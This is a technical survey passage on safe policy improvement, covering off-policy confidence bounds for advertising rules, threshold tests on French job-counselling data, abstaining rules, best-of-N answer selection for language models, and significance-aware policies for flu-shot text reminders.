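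A useful lower bound is hard to compute because the weights multiply across visits. Suppose the current rule picks between two kinds of advertisement with equal probability, and a new rule would always show the first kind. Over 20 visits, only about one visitor in a million saw the first kind every time. That visitor has a weight of $2^{20}$, or about a million, and everyone else has a weight of zero. With a few thousand records, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, but if the records include such a visitor and that visitor clicked, it will be far too high. The problem is milder for less extreme rules, but most of the $X_i$ are still close to zero, and the average depends on a few very large ones.

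A companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), measured this on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 100,000 runs, called trajectories, the weighted returns $X_i$ averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on their true average, which cannot be negative.

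Their solution is to replace every $X_i$ above some cutoff $c$ with $c$ itself. This can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on $V(\pi)$. If $\bar Y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the truncated values, the bound is

$$L_{\text{CI}}=\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

A high cutoff makes the second term large, while a low one discards too much of the real return. The proof holds only if the cutoff is fixed in advance, so the algorithm chooses $c$ on a twentieth of the test records and computes the bound on the rest. On the Mountain Car data, the best cutoff was around 100 and the bound was 0.154. This concentration inequality bound is the only exact one of the three, meaning that for independent records its error rate is at most $\delta$ at every sample size, however heavy the tail.

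The second bound comes from Student's t-test. It subtracts about 1.65 standard errors from the ordinary average when $\delta$ is 5% and the sample is large. This is correct if the average is normally distributed. That becomes nearly true as records accumulate, but with a heavy tail it can take a very large number of records. Until then, the t-test is usually too cautious. A small sample tends to miss the largest values, which makes the average too low, and a sample that includes one has a much larger standard error. Thomas and colleagues point out that the t-test is not guaranteed to be cautious.

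The third method is the BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap. It draws 2,000 new samples from the records with replacement, computes the average of each, and takes roughly the fifth percentile of those averages, with corrections for bias and skew. It assumes that the distribution of the recorded values matches the true one. Medical researchers often use BCa, but like the t-test it can exceed the permitted error rate. Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "safe" with the concentration bound and "semi-safe" with either of the other two methods.

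The concentration bound's guarantee is exact, but it requires a larger margin than the t-test. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound subtracts 2.72 standard errors plus $8.6c/(n-1)$. With $n=1{,}000$ records, a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of $c=5$, the margin is 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the t-test. Even without the cutoff term, the bound would need nearly three times as many records as the t-test to get the same margin.

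Thomas and colleagues checked the error rates of all three on draws from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution with a known mean. They used samples of 20 to 2,000 draws and repeated the check 100,000 times. The concentration bound was never above the true mean. The t-test's error rate started well below 5% and rose toward 5% as samples grew, while BCa's stayed around 5%. In the dissertation's version, with a million repetitions, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

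They describe the gamma distribution's upper tail as similar to that of the weighted returns, which seems to overstate the similarity. A draw ten times the mean occurs about four times in 100 million, whereas the largest Mountain Car return was over 1,600 times the average. The check is therefore little help in judging how far to trust the two approximate bounds when the weights are extreme.

### Staying close to the current rule

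With 50 trajectories the search set has only ten, and a search over every possible rule will easily find one that happens to suit those ten. To limit this overfitting, Thomas and colleagues mix the new rule with the initial one:

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid s)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the initial rule shows an advertisement with probability 0.4, the mixed rule must show it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small $\alpha$ reduces the risk of overfitting, but it also limits how good the mixed rule can be.

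The algorithm uses cross-validation to set the balance, $\alpha$. It divides the search set into up to 20 parts. For each value of $\alpha$, it finds the best mixed rule on all parts but one, computes $f$ for that rule on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. It then uses the $\alpha$ with the highest average score to find the best mixed rule on the whole search set.

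Mixing also shrinks the weights. In the example with two kinds of advertisement, $\alpha=0.5$ caps the probability of the first kind at 0.75. The largest possible weight over 20 visits therefore falls from about a million to about 3,300, and no visitor has a weight of zero.

### Results at a 5% error level

On Mountain Car, the concentration bound never led to a rule change with 50 trajectories. It produced improvements with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation set the mixing weight. The t-test needed less data, and BCa needed the least. All three methods reached an optimal rule with 5,000 trajectories.

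The advertising study used a simulator of visitors based on data from a Fortune 20 company, so the true value of every rule could be calculated. The runs covered up to 3,000 simulated visitors. BCa again needed the least data and the concentration bound the most. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes bootstrap bounds as needing about an order of magnitude less data.

The companion paper reports a less encouraging result for advertising. It used a simulator built from another company's data to evaluate a rule proposed by an ordinary learning algorithm. The rule was truly better, with 0.086 clicks per visitor against 0.0765 for the existing rule, a gain of 12%. The concentration bound needed 2 million visitors to confirm any improvement. If clicks vary about as much as independent rare events do, a randomised comparison of the two rules would usually detect that gain with around 11,000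 visitors on each. But it would show the untested rule to 11,000 people, which the method is meant to avoid. The gap between 3,000 and 2 million visitors is probably partly due to the search, which favours rules it can verify, but the two simulators also differ.

Theocharous and colleagues compared the three bounds on real records from a bank's campaign, in which about 250,000 of 4 million interactions had randomly chosen offers. The bounds were in the same order, with BCa highest and the concentration bound lowest. Nobody knew the rule's true value, so this comparison shows which bound is tighter but not whether any was too high.

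As for errors, no run on the grid problem or in the advertising simulator adopted a rule below the bar, and on Mountain Car the error rate was below 0.6% for every version of the algorithm. These rates are well under the permitted 5%. (The advertising result is weak evidence, since each curve averages only ten runs. Ten runs would contain no error 60% of the time even if each had a 5% chance of one.)

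The procedure made far fewer errors than it was allowed, so it could have set a lower threshold and adopted more good rules. It is hard to tell how much power it lost, because the error rates were also low for another reason. The initial rules left plenty of room for improvement, so most candidates were probably better than the bar, and adopting a better rule is never an error. Mountain Car gives clearer evidence of lost power, because the concentration bound needed so much data there before it allowed any change. Later methods recover some of this power. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, which keeps the current rule for people about whom the data are unclear. In the paper's simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method found improvements more often than two versions of the 2015 algorithm.

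### Repeating the procedure

An advertiser that keeps collecting data can run the algorithm repeatedly. Thomas and colleagues call this version Daedalus, after the mythical father who urged Icarus to be cautious. In each round, the site serves a batch of visitors with the best rule adopted so far, adds a fifth of the new records to the search set and the rest to the test set, and looks for another candidate. If the candidate passes the safety test and also looks better than every rule adopted so far, the site adopts it and empties the test set.

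Repeating the search and test makes better use of the data, because a good rule generates more records of the choices that an even better rule would make. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories, a single search followed by a t-test or BCa test reached an average return of about 0.6, while the repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

But each round also brings a new chance of a false adoption. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$, however large $k$ was. Thomas corrected this limit to $k\delta$ in the 2017 erratum. At a 5% error level, the limit is 50% after ten rounds, not 10%, and after 20 rounds it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A round in the dissertation's advertising experiment was 25,000 visitors, about a week's data for a small company, so the limit would reach 100% in under five months. The true risk may be much lower. If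 the rounds were independent, the limit after 20 rounds would be 64%, as with the clinic's twenty separate tests, but the rounds share a search set, and Thomas leaves open whether this lower limit holds.

Emptying the test set after each adoption wastes data, so the experiments with repeated improvement used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps it. This weakens the guarantee further, because the test records indirectly influence which candidate is later tested on them. Results on the first test set determine which rule the next visitors get, and those visitors' records enter the search set and influence the next candidate. That candidate is then tested on data that includes the first test set.

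Thomas and colleagues expect the effect to be small, since almost all of the influence passes through a single yes-or-no result. They also expect the concentration bound to be conservative enough to more than offset it. That second argument does not apply to BCa, whose error rate is already close to the limit. With the concentration bound, Daedalus2's exact guarantee holds only until the first change of rule, so the low error rates in the repeated experiments are encouraging, but the procedure has not been fully proven.

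*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows how to keep one guarantee over any number of rounds. In the simplest form, the first test gets half of the total error allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on. These shares never add up to more than the whole, but later tests become very strict. With a total of 5%, the tenth test would have an error level of 0.045%. The paper's method, Dejavu, makes later tests less strict by passing on to them the share of any test that led to an adoption.

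They compared Dejavu with the 2015 method on three simulated control tasks, where a new rule had to keep a cost below a limit. The 2015 method stayed safe but, in their words, "barely moves at all", while Dejavu made more progress. But the methods differed in how they found candidates as well as how they tested them. Dejavu trained its candidates in a simulator, whereas the 2015 method had to find them using a fifth of the real records.

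### When visitors change

All of these guarantees assume stationarity, meaning that future visitors arrive and respond in the same way as past ones. A person's behaviour may change from visit to visit, but the overall pattern must stay the same from one month's visitors to the next. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption fails, and note that companies often retrain their advertising rules every day for this reason. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017), Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues call the assumption "typically false, particularly for digital marketing".

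Cautious bounds make the problem worse because they require more records, so a site has to rely on older ones. Thomas argues in the dissertation that when there are many records, the t-test's false assumption of normality may matter less than the false assumption of stationarity. An advertiser whose visitors change quickly may be better off with an approximate bound computed from two weeks of records than an exact one computed from six months.

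## Job counselling in France: testing several cutoffs at once

The advertising method tests only one candidate, so it can keep the current rule even when another candidate would have passed. In *CSPI-MT*, presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2025, Cho and colleagues also separate the search from the test, but they can test several candidates together.

Their method covers threshold rules, which treat everyone whose score is at or above some cutoff. The score can be a measure of illness, a predicted benefit or a person's age. Treating nobody and treating everybody also count as threshold rules, with a cutoff above or below every score. If the baseline treats nobody and a new cutoff passes the test, that is evidence that the people at or above the cutoff benefit on average. If the baseline treats everybody, a pass is evidence that treatment harms the people below the cutoff on average.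 Some subgroups may still respond differently.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on records from a large randomised experiment in France, which offered 33,797 unemployed people either a privately run or a publicly run counselling programme. The outcome is whether a person found work within six months. In their hypothetical decision, the baseline sends everyone to the private programme, and a new rule would send people above a certain age to the public one. The test is semi-synthetic, as each simulated experiment draws 25,000 records with replacement from the real ones. The outcomes are real, but nobody observed how the same person would have done in the other programme, so the "true" gains are also estimates.

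### Why the baseline should not be a fixed number

Cho and colleagues compare a new rule with the baseline directly, because a fixed threshold, such as $v_0$ in the 2015 algorithm, does not account for uncertainty in the baseline's value. How much this omission matters depends on how $v_0$ was obtained.

Suppose a test set has 20,000 job seekers, half of them assigned at random to each programme, and 20% find work under either one. The baseline sends everyone to the private programme, and a new rule would move the oldest 10% to the public one. In the IPW estimate of one rule's value, a person contributes 2 if they found work in the programme the rule would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this contribution is 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2², or 0.36, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.42 percentage points.

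When one rule's estimate is subtracted from the other's using the same records, the contributions of the 90% of people on whom the rules agree cancel. The other 10% each contribute 2 or −2 if they found work. The variance is only 0.1 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the standard error of this paired difference is 0.20 points.

| Comparison | Standard error assumed | Estimated gain needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
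| New rule against a fixed number | 0.42 points | 0.70 points |
| New rule against a baseline estimated on other people | 0.60 points | 0.99 points |
| Paired difference on the same people | 0.20 points | 0.33 points |

If the fixed number came from a separate sample of the same size, the true standard error is 0.60 points but the test uses 0.42, so a useless rule would pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%. If it came from the same records, the test is far too strict. A rule that raised employment by half a point would pass about 16% of the time, compared with 80% for the paired test. Separate samples would each need nine times as many people to match the paired test's precision.

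Cho and colleagues estimate the paired difference with AIPW. For a cutoff $c$, with rule $\pi_c$ and baseline $\pi_0$ (each equal to 1 for people it treats and 0 for the others), the estimated improvement is

$$\hat\tau(c)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\pi_c(X_i)-\pi_0(X_i)\bigr)\bigl(\hat\psi_{1i}-\hat\psi_{0i}\bigr),$$

where $\hat\psi_{ai}$ is person $i$'s AIPW term for treatment $a$. The first bracket is zero for everyone whose treatment would stay the same. Each person's prediction comes from a model fitted on other people.

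### Choosing which cutoffs to test

As in the 2015 method, a random fifth of the records serves for the search and the rest for the test. On the search set, Cho and colleagues estimate the improvement $\hat\tau(c)$ for every candidate cutoff and use its variance to work out $s(c)$, the standard error that the estimate should have on the larger test set. The predicted chance that the cutoff will pass a test at error level $\delta$ is then

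$$\hat P(c)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\tau(c)}{s(c)}-z_{1-\delta}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 at the 5% level. The 2015 search recorded only whether a candidate was expected to pass, while a probability also distinguishes near misses from candidates with almost no chance of passing.

Here are two possible cutoffs for the job seekers, with standard errors that match the earlier calculation. The estimated improvements are invented.

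| People moved to the public programme | Estimated improvement | Standard error on the test set | Predicted chance of passing | Chance × improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest 10% | 0.45 points | 0.20 points | 73% | 0.33 |
| Oldest 40% | 0.80 points | 0.40 points | 64% | 0.51 |

The simpler version of the method, CSPI (calibrated safe policy improvement), tests only the cutoff with the highest product of chance and improvement, which here is the oldest 40%. It adopts that cutoff if the estimated improvement on the test set is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero.

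This choice is fragile because the search set is a quarter the size of the test set, which makes its standard errors twice as large. They are 0.4 and 0.8 points for the two cutoffs, about the size of the estimated improvements. The winner's curse also tends to make the predicted chances of passing too high.

CSPI-MT (MT stands for "multiple testing") begins its list with the cutoff most likely to pass, here the oldest 10%. It then considers the cutoffs with larger estimated improvements, starting with those whose estimates are most closely correlated with the first cutoff's. It adds a cutoff only if the predicted lower bounds for the whole list stay above zero.

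To find the threshold for a whole list of cutoffs, Cho and colleagues draw 10,000 sets of simulated errors from a joint normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the estimates. They divide each error by its standard error and record the largest result in each set. The threshold is the value that 95% of these maxima fall below. For the two cutoffs here, it is 1.92, because their estimates have a correlation of about 0.5. It would be about 1.95 if the estimates were independent, and close to 1.645 if the two cutoffs moved nearly the same people.

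With a threshold of 1.92, both predicted lower bounds are just above zero, so both cutoffs are tested. If the estimates were accurate, at least one cutoff would pass about 75% of the time, compared with 64% if only the cutoff for the oldest 40% were tested.

CSPI-MT then computes new estimates, correlations and bounds on the test set. If several cutoffs pass, it re-estimates their improvements on all the records and adopts the cutoff with the highest estimate. Reusing the search data does not weaken the guarantee, because when all the bounds hold at once, every cutoff that passed is better than the baseline. The final estimate is still subject to the winner's curse.

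### More detections, and where they come from

Cho and colleagues compared both versions with the 2015 method on the French data and on three artificial designs, running 500 simulations at each error level. In the artificial designs, scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and outcomes are very noisy.

| Design | Effect of treatment | Baseline | CSPI and CSPI-MT pass rate at δ = 0.05, compared with the 2015 t-test |
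|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Equal to the score on average | Treat nobody | More than double |
| Extremes only | +4 for the top eighth of scores, −2 for the bottom eighth, otherwise 0 on average | Treat everybody | More than double |
| French job seekers | Estimated; the score is age | Private programme for all | About 50% higher |
| No better cutoff | −0.25 on average at every score | Treat nobody | Any pass is an error |

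At the strictest error level they tried, 1%, the average improvement was at least four times as large as with the t-test version.

Pairing does not explain these gains, because Cho and colleagues had already modified the older method to use paired differences. One remaining advantage was the outcome model, since the older method used IPW without one. In the artificial designs, a perfect outcome model would cut the variance of the estimated difference from about 1,400 to 500, equivalent to having 2.8 times as many people. The designs favoured using an outcome model, because the analysts fitted linear models and the most important true relationships were linear. For the French data they used boosted trees, which learn more slowly, and the advantage was smaller.

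The version of the 2015 method with a concentration bound found no improvements, even though at least half of the candidate cutoffs were better than the baseline. However, Cho and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, not the truncated bound that Thomas and colleagues had developed to avoid its weakness. With the constants Cho and colleagues report for the French data, a rule needed an estimated gain of 9.7 percentage points in the employment rate to pass. The method might have found an improvement with a better finite-sample bound.

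Testing several cutoffs helped most in the design where only the extremes respond. In that design, the best change is to stop treating the bottom eighth. Stopping treatment for the whole bottom half has the same true gain, because the additional people are unaffected on average, but it doubles the standard error. A search on a fifth of the records can easily pick the noisier cutoff, but CSPI-MT can test both.

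The design with no better cutoff tests how often each method adopts one by mistake. Adopting the cutoff with the highest estimated gain was a mistake more than 80% of the time, while CSPI, CSPI-MT and both versions of the older method stayed below the permitted error rate at every level from 1% to 20%. This is a useful check, but a harm closer to zero would make it harder to pass. The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text and 2,000 in a figure caption. For a rule that treats everybody, the loss of 0.25 is about half a standard error on the test set with 2,000 people and about one standard error with 12,000. Either way, a single 5% test would accept that rule less than 2% of the time.

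The guarantee is asymptotic, so at any sample size the chance of a false adoption could be above $\delta$. The proof requires that the share of people whose treatment a candidate changes does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. It also requires the product of the errors in the outcome model and the propensities to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A randomised experiment with recorded propensities easily meets this second condition, but records of ordinary practice may not.

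A follow-up by several of the same researchers uses all the records for both steps instead of splitting them. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) argue in *SNPL* that with many candidates and weak effects, the two parts of a split often favour different rules, while correcting for every candidate makes the bounds too wide. Their method uses a technique from data privacy to limit how much the records can influence which rules are tested, then widens the bounds to allow for the remaining influence. It also handles several outcomes at once. A company might want to send text messages that bring users back without raising its messaging costs beyond a set limit. The method caps the probability that the chosen rule breaches any such limit. On data from a company's text messages, it raised detection rates by up to 300%.

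### Leaving unclear cases to the baseline

A threshold rule puts everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people for whom the data are inconclusive. Sawarni and colleagues let a rule abstain for these people and leave them with the baseline.

Abstaining can make a rule more likely to pass the test even when it doesn't increase the true gain. Suppose a new rule moves 40% of the job seekers to the public programme and raises the overall employment rate by 0.6 points. Only a quarter of the people moved benefit, and the rest would do equally well in either programme. If the estimated improvement has a standard error of 0.40 points, the rule would pass a 5% test about 44% of the time. If the rule left the unaffected people with the baseline, the gain would still be 0.6 points, but the standard error would fall to 0.20 and the rule would pass 91% of the time.

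It is hard to find these people without accurately estimating everyone's treatment effect. Sawarni and colleagues look for disagreement among good rules. They use half of the search set to find the rule with the highest estimated value, as in EWM, and to collect all the other rules whose estimated values are too close to the highest to rule out. For each of these other rules, they build a version that abstains wherever it disagrees with the first rule. They use the other half to choose among these versions.

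Here, the value of abstaining for a person is the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$. The better treatment beats that average by half the size of the treatment effect, so abstaining has the higher value when the effect is smaller than $2p$. For a fixed bonus, regret shrinks at a rate of roughly $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for EWM. But this regret counts the bonus as part of the rule's value, so the faster rate does not imply that people's actual outcomes approach the best possible ones that quickly.

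For safe policy improvement, they repeat the search with bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, using the baseline wherever a rule abstains. They test the resulting rules in that order and adopt the first one that passes. Each of the five tests has an error level of 1%, so the total stays within 5%. Larger bonuses usually produce rules that change fewer people's treatment. In the job seekers example, the rule that abstains would still pass 75% of the time at the 1% level.

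Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with the 2015 algorithm and with a simpler procedure that finds the EWM rule and tests it once. They used artificial data with five characteristics, varying the noise and the gap between the baseline and the best rule. At a 5% error level, their method adopted a rule worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs. With 1,000 records or more, it also found a better rule more often than the simpler procedure, and its adopted rules had the largest average gain. With 500 or fewer, the simpler procedure worked better, probably because the abstaining method divides the search set again and requires an estimated gain of 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.645. The experiments do not include CSPI-MT, so it is unclear whether it or the abstaining method would do better on a problem with cutoffs.

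### Choosing how many answers a language model samples

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of fallback. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to a question and a separate scoring model picks one. A larger $N$ helps if the scores are reliable, but otherwise it gives the scoring model more chances to pick a bad answer that it rates highly. Schweisthal and colleagues use past questions, each with one graded answer, to estimate the paired improvement of each larger $N$, up to 256, over the baseline of a single answer. An answer that outscores a share $F$ of the model's other answers gets a weight of about $NF^{N-1}$, so they need its rank but not the probability that the model would write it. They compute simultaneous lower bounds for all the values of $N$ and choose the $N$ with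 the highest bound, or a single answer if no bound is above zero.

They tested this on school mathematics problems with three small language models and two scoring models, using 3,973 past questions. When the language model Qwen3.5-4B was paired with the scoring model OASST, a single answer was best. Choosing the $N$ with the highest AIPW estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of 100 runs, and the safe rule reduced this to 14%. With IPW the figures were 77% and 1%. The 14% is well above the nominal 5%, probably because at $N=256$ the weighting reduces the effective sample to only about 25 questions, too few for the normal approximation behind the bounds. The safe rule also reduced the gains when more answers helped. With the better scoring model, Skywork, Qwen's average gain fell from 2.9 to 2.2 percentage points with AIPW, and from 2.6 to 0.4 with IPW.

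### How much data an improvement needs

All of these methods try to find some rule that beats the baseline, which can take much less data than identifying the best rule. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) compares the two tasks in a simple setting with $k$ equally common types of people and two treatments, where $n$ people of each type receive each treatment. Outcomes are normally distributed with known variances. An algorithm may decline to answer, but its probabilities of declining and of giving a wrong answer must each be at most $\delta$.

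To identify the best rule, the algorithm has to know for every type whether the treatment helps or harms. It is enough to have

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2\ln(2k/\delta)}{\tau_{\min}^2},$$

where $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest treatment effect of any type, ignoring its sign, and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of the difference between a treated and an untreated person of the same type. The same formula applies to finding an improving rule, which Bastani and colleagues define as one that beats both treating everybody and treating nobody. But $\tau_{\min}$ then has to describe only two types, one that the treatment clearly helps and one that it clearly harms. The algorithm can abstain for the others.

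Suppose there are 20 types, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 5%. The treatment changes the outcome by 0.5 for most types, helping some and harming others, but by only 0.05 for one type. About 214 people per type and treatment are enough to find an improving rule, while the formula gives about 21,400 for the best rule. Both numbers are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary. However, the lower bounds that Bastani and colleagues prove also grow a hundredfold when the relevant effect is ten times smaller. If the effect for one type is exactly zero, no amount of data will show which treatment is better for it, so an algorithm that has to be sure about every type will never finish.

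That comparison is somewhat unfair to EWM, which is designed to achieve low regret, not to certify that its rule is the best. In the example, choosing the wrong treatment for the type with the small effect would lower the average outcome by only 0.05 for a twentieth of the population, or 0.0025 per person across the whole population.

Sometimes the data can show that a better rule exists without showing which one it is. Suppose there are 10,000 types, with one treated and one untreated person of each. If the treatment helped no type, the treated person would do better in at most about 5,000 pairs, give or take 50. A count of 5,300 would be strong evidence that it helps some types, but one pair per type is far too little data to tell which. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen, though their proof covers only algorithms that always treat the types with the strongest evidence of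 benefit first. An agency in this position would have reason to run a larger experiment before giving up on a new rule.

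## Text messages for flu vaccination: choosing rules that can pass the test

Cho and colleagues could list the possible cutoffs on a single score and predict each one's chance of passing a test. A pharmacy choosing among 22 messages based on each patient's age, sex, neighbourhood and medical history has far too many possible rules to list. In *Beating the Winner's Curse*, Bastani and colleagues derive a formula for the rules that offer the best combinations of expected gain and expected significance. They call the method inference-aware policy optimization and apply it to a randomised study of flu shot reminders.

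### Twenty-two reminders

The records come from *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022). In autumn 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to one of 22 text reminders or to no message, so each option had about 30,000 patients. Depending on the reminder, patients might receive a joke about the flu, a statement that more Americans than ever were getting the shot, or a request to text back a promise to get it.

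The Communication Initiative's summary, *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, reports that 29.4% of the patients who received no message got a flu shot at the pharmacy by the end of December. The messages raised this rate by 2.0 percentage points on average. The best was a pair of texts sent three days apart, the second saying that a flu shot was "waiting for you". It raised the rate by 2.9 points, an estimate the researchers reduced to 2.7 to allow for the winner's curse.

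The trial's registration, the University of Pennsylvania's *Testing Multiple Behavioral Science Strategies to Increase Flu-Shot Rates*, lists a second aim of using machine learning to find which messages work best for whom. This is much harder than finding the best message overall, because the messages differed only slightly in their average effects and any one kind of patient makes up a small part of each trial group. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) acknowledge in *A guide to megastudies* that such studies have "yet to yield exciting advances" on what works best for whom.

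### The expected z-score

It is easiest to start with two options, a message or no message. Suppose the experiment sent person $i$ the message with probability $e_i$, and a new rule would send it with probability $e_i+\alpha_i$. The baseline is the experiment's own random assignment. The IPW estimate of the improvement is then

$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_iD_i,\qquad D_i=\begin{cases}Y_i/e_i & \text{if person } i \text{ got the message,}\\ -Y_i/(1-e_i) & \text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

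The average of $D_i$ over repeated experiments is $\tau_i$, the effect of the message on person $i$. Let $\eta_i$ be its variance. The z-score is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb E[Z]=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\tau_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\alpha_i^2\eta_i}}.$$

To pass a one-sided 5% test, a rule's z-score must exceed 1.645. The z-score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so a rule with a higher expected z-score is more likely to pass.

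The value–significance frontier contains every rule that no other rule beats on both expected improvement and expected z-score. To find it, Bastani and colleagues fix the expected improvement and look for the rule with the smallest variance. Each person's contribution to the improvement grows in proportion to $\alpha_i$, but their contribution to the variance grows with $\alpha_i^2$. The first small change therefore adds little variance for any person, and each further change of the same size adds more.

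At the minimum, a little more improvement must cost the same extra variance whichever person it comes from. If it cost less for one person, the rule could change that person's treatment more and somebody else's less. Increasing $\alpha_i$ slightly adds variance in proportion to $2\alpha_i\eta_i$ and improvement in proportion to $\tau_i$. The ratio $\alpha_i\eta_i/\tau_i$ therefore has to be the same for everyone, which gives

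$$\alpha_i=c\,\frac{\tau_i}{\eta_i}.$$

As $c$ increases from zero, each person's probability moves away from its recorded value at a rate equal to the effect divided by the variance. The probability rises if the message helps that person, falls if the message harms them, and stops at 1 or 0.

Until somebody reaches a limit, doubling $c$ doubles both the improvement and its standard error. The expected z-score stays at its highest possible value, $\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^2/\eta_i}$, so there is no reason to stop earlier. After that, the people whose benefit is easiest to measure have no more to contribute, and any further improvement lowers the expected z-score. The frontier ends when everybody has reached 0 or 1, which is the value-maximising rule. Every earlier rule on it still assigns at least one person's treatment at random. (If everybody reaches a limit at the same moment, the frontier is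 a single rule.)

Randomising adds power because it can leave some people's probabilities at their recorded values. Those people have $\alpha_i=0$ and add no noise to the comparison. The abstaining rules tested on artificial data gained power in the same way, by keeping the baseline for unclear cases. In the vaccination study the baseline is random, so only a random rule can match it.

Mixing the whole rule with the baseline, as Thomas and colleagues did for advertisements, does not increase power when there is only one decision per person, because it multiplies every $\alpha_i$ by the same number and leaves the z-score unchanged. The extra power comes from moving some people further from the baseline than others.

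### Two people, one of them easy to measure

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two people who each had an even chance of treatment. Both have an average outcome of +1 if treated and −1 if not, so the treatment effect is 2 for each. The standard deviation of the outcome is 1 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. In this setting $\eta_i$ is four times the variance of the outcome, or 4 for the first person and 0.04 for the second. The second person's probability therefore moves 100 times as fast as the first person's.

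The table shows four rules on the frontier, all of which treat the second person with certainty. The last column assumes normally distributed outcomes and a one-sided 5% test.

| First person's chance of treatment | Expected improvement per person | Expected z-score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.505 | 10.0 | Nearly 100% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 5.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2.9 | 90% |
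| 100% (value-maximising) | 1.00 | 2.0 | 64% |

The rule with the best z-score is almost certain to pass the test, but it gives up nearly half of the possible improvement, and the entire loss falls on the first person. The loss can be larger when the person whose benefit is hard to measure also has more to gain. If the treatment had an effect of 4 on the first person, the rule would still treat that person only 51% of the time and achieve about a third of the possible improvement. An agency that always chose the rule with the best z-score would keep treating people with variable outcomes too rarely, however much the treatment helped them.

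Extra data can make it harder to prove that the value-maximising rule is an improvement. Treating 25 people like the first person in the example gives an expected z-score of 5. Suppose we add 75 people with equally noisy outcomes but only a tenth of the effect. The treatment helps them too, so the value-maximising rule treats everybody, but its expected z-score falls to 3.25. The best possible z-score rises slightly, to 5.07, because the rule that achieves it barely changes the treatment of the new people.

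Both calculations rely on outcomes centred around zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov's warning about adding constants to outcomes is especially important here. If every outcome in the two-person example were 10 higher, the best expected z-score would fall from 10 to 0.14, even though the effects would be the same. Subtracting a prediction from each outcome first, as AIPW does, avoids most of this loss.

### What the messages achieved

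With more than two messages to choose from, the method sets a threshold for each patient and moves probability from messages whose expected outcomes fall below it to those whose outcomes exceed it. When a message's probability reaches zero, the method drops that message and recalculates the threshold. Bastani and colleagues conclude that a rule designed to reach statistical significance focuses on eliminating each patient's bad options.

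Nobody knows the true means and variances, so the method estimates them with a model. Bastani and colleagues trained a separate honest random forest for each of the 23 options, using the records of 474,667 patients. They used the forests to calculate the frontier and evaluated its rules with IPW on another 203,429 patients. The outcome was vaccination by 31 October, and 25.6% of all these patients were vaccinated by then.

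The value-maximising rule sends each patient the message with the best prediction. The forests predicted that this would raise the vaccination rate by 20% over the random mix, but the test data showed a gain of 3.5%, which was not significant. Both figures must be relative changes. A rule that gives each patient a single option matches the option assigned in the experiment for about one patient in 23, or some 8,800 of the test patients, which implies a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. A gain of 3.5 percentage points would therefore have been significant, at seven standard errors, whereas 3.5% of 25.6% is only 0.9 points, or less than two standard errors.

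Bastani and colleagues compare this rule with two others from the frontier. In the table, overlap is the share of probability that a rule and the experiment place on the same options. It is 1 when the rule matches the experiment and about 1/23 (0.043) when the rule gives every patient one option.

| Rule | Gain on test data | Significance | Patients with a single option | Average options per patient | Overlap |
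|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-maximising | 3.5% | Not significant at 95% | 100% | 1 | 0.045 |
| Frontier rule | About 3.5% | 95% | 47% | 1.7 | 0.074 |
| More cautious frontier rule | About half as much | 99% | 0% | 9.4 | 0.361 |

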